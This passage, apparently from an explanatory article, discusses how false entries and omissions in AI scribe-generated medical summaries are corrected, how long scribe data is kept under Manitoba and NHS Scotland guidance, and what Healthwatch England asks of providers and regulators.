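These rights work best for a plainly false entry, such as a disease the patient never had. An omission is harder to challenge because the patient has to know what the summary should have included. The Next Web points out that relying on patients leaves the final check to the people least equipped to know this.

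Correcting the summary alone may not be enough, because by the time a patient notices a false diagnosis, it may also be in a referral letter, a list of coded conditions and another hospital's files. Staff need to correct the coded entry as well as the text and tell everyone who received the document. They should keep the original wording visible, marked as wrong, so that anyone investigating a later treatment decision can see what the doctor read. The hospital should also report the error to the vendor, since the same fault may have affected other patients.

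Staff can check a chart summary against its source notes years later because those notes stay in the record, but a scribe's data may be deleted much sooner. Manitoba tells clinics to set their scribes to keep data for 30 days, and NHS Scotland expects scribes to delete session data automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it. This protects privacy, but a patient who notices a mistake after two months may have no recording to prove it.

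Healthwatch England wants patients to know whom to contact about an error and which body to turn to if the provider doesn't resolve it. It also wants regulators to agree on what clinicians must check, and how.
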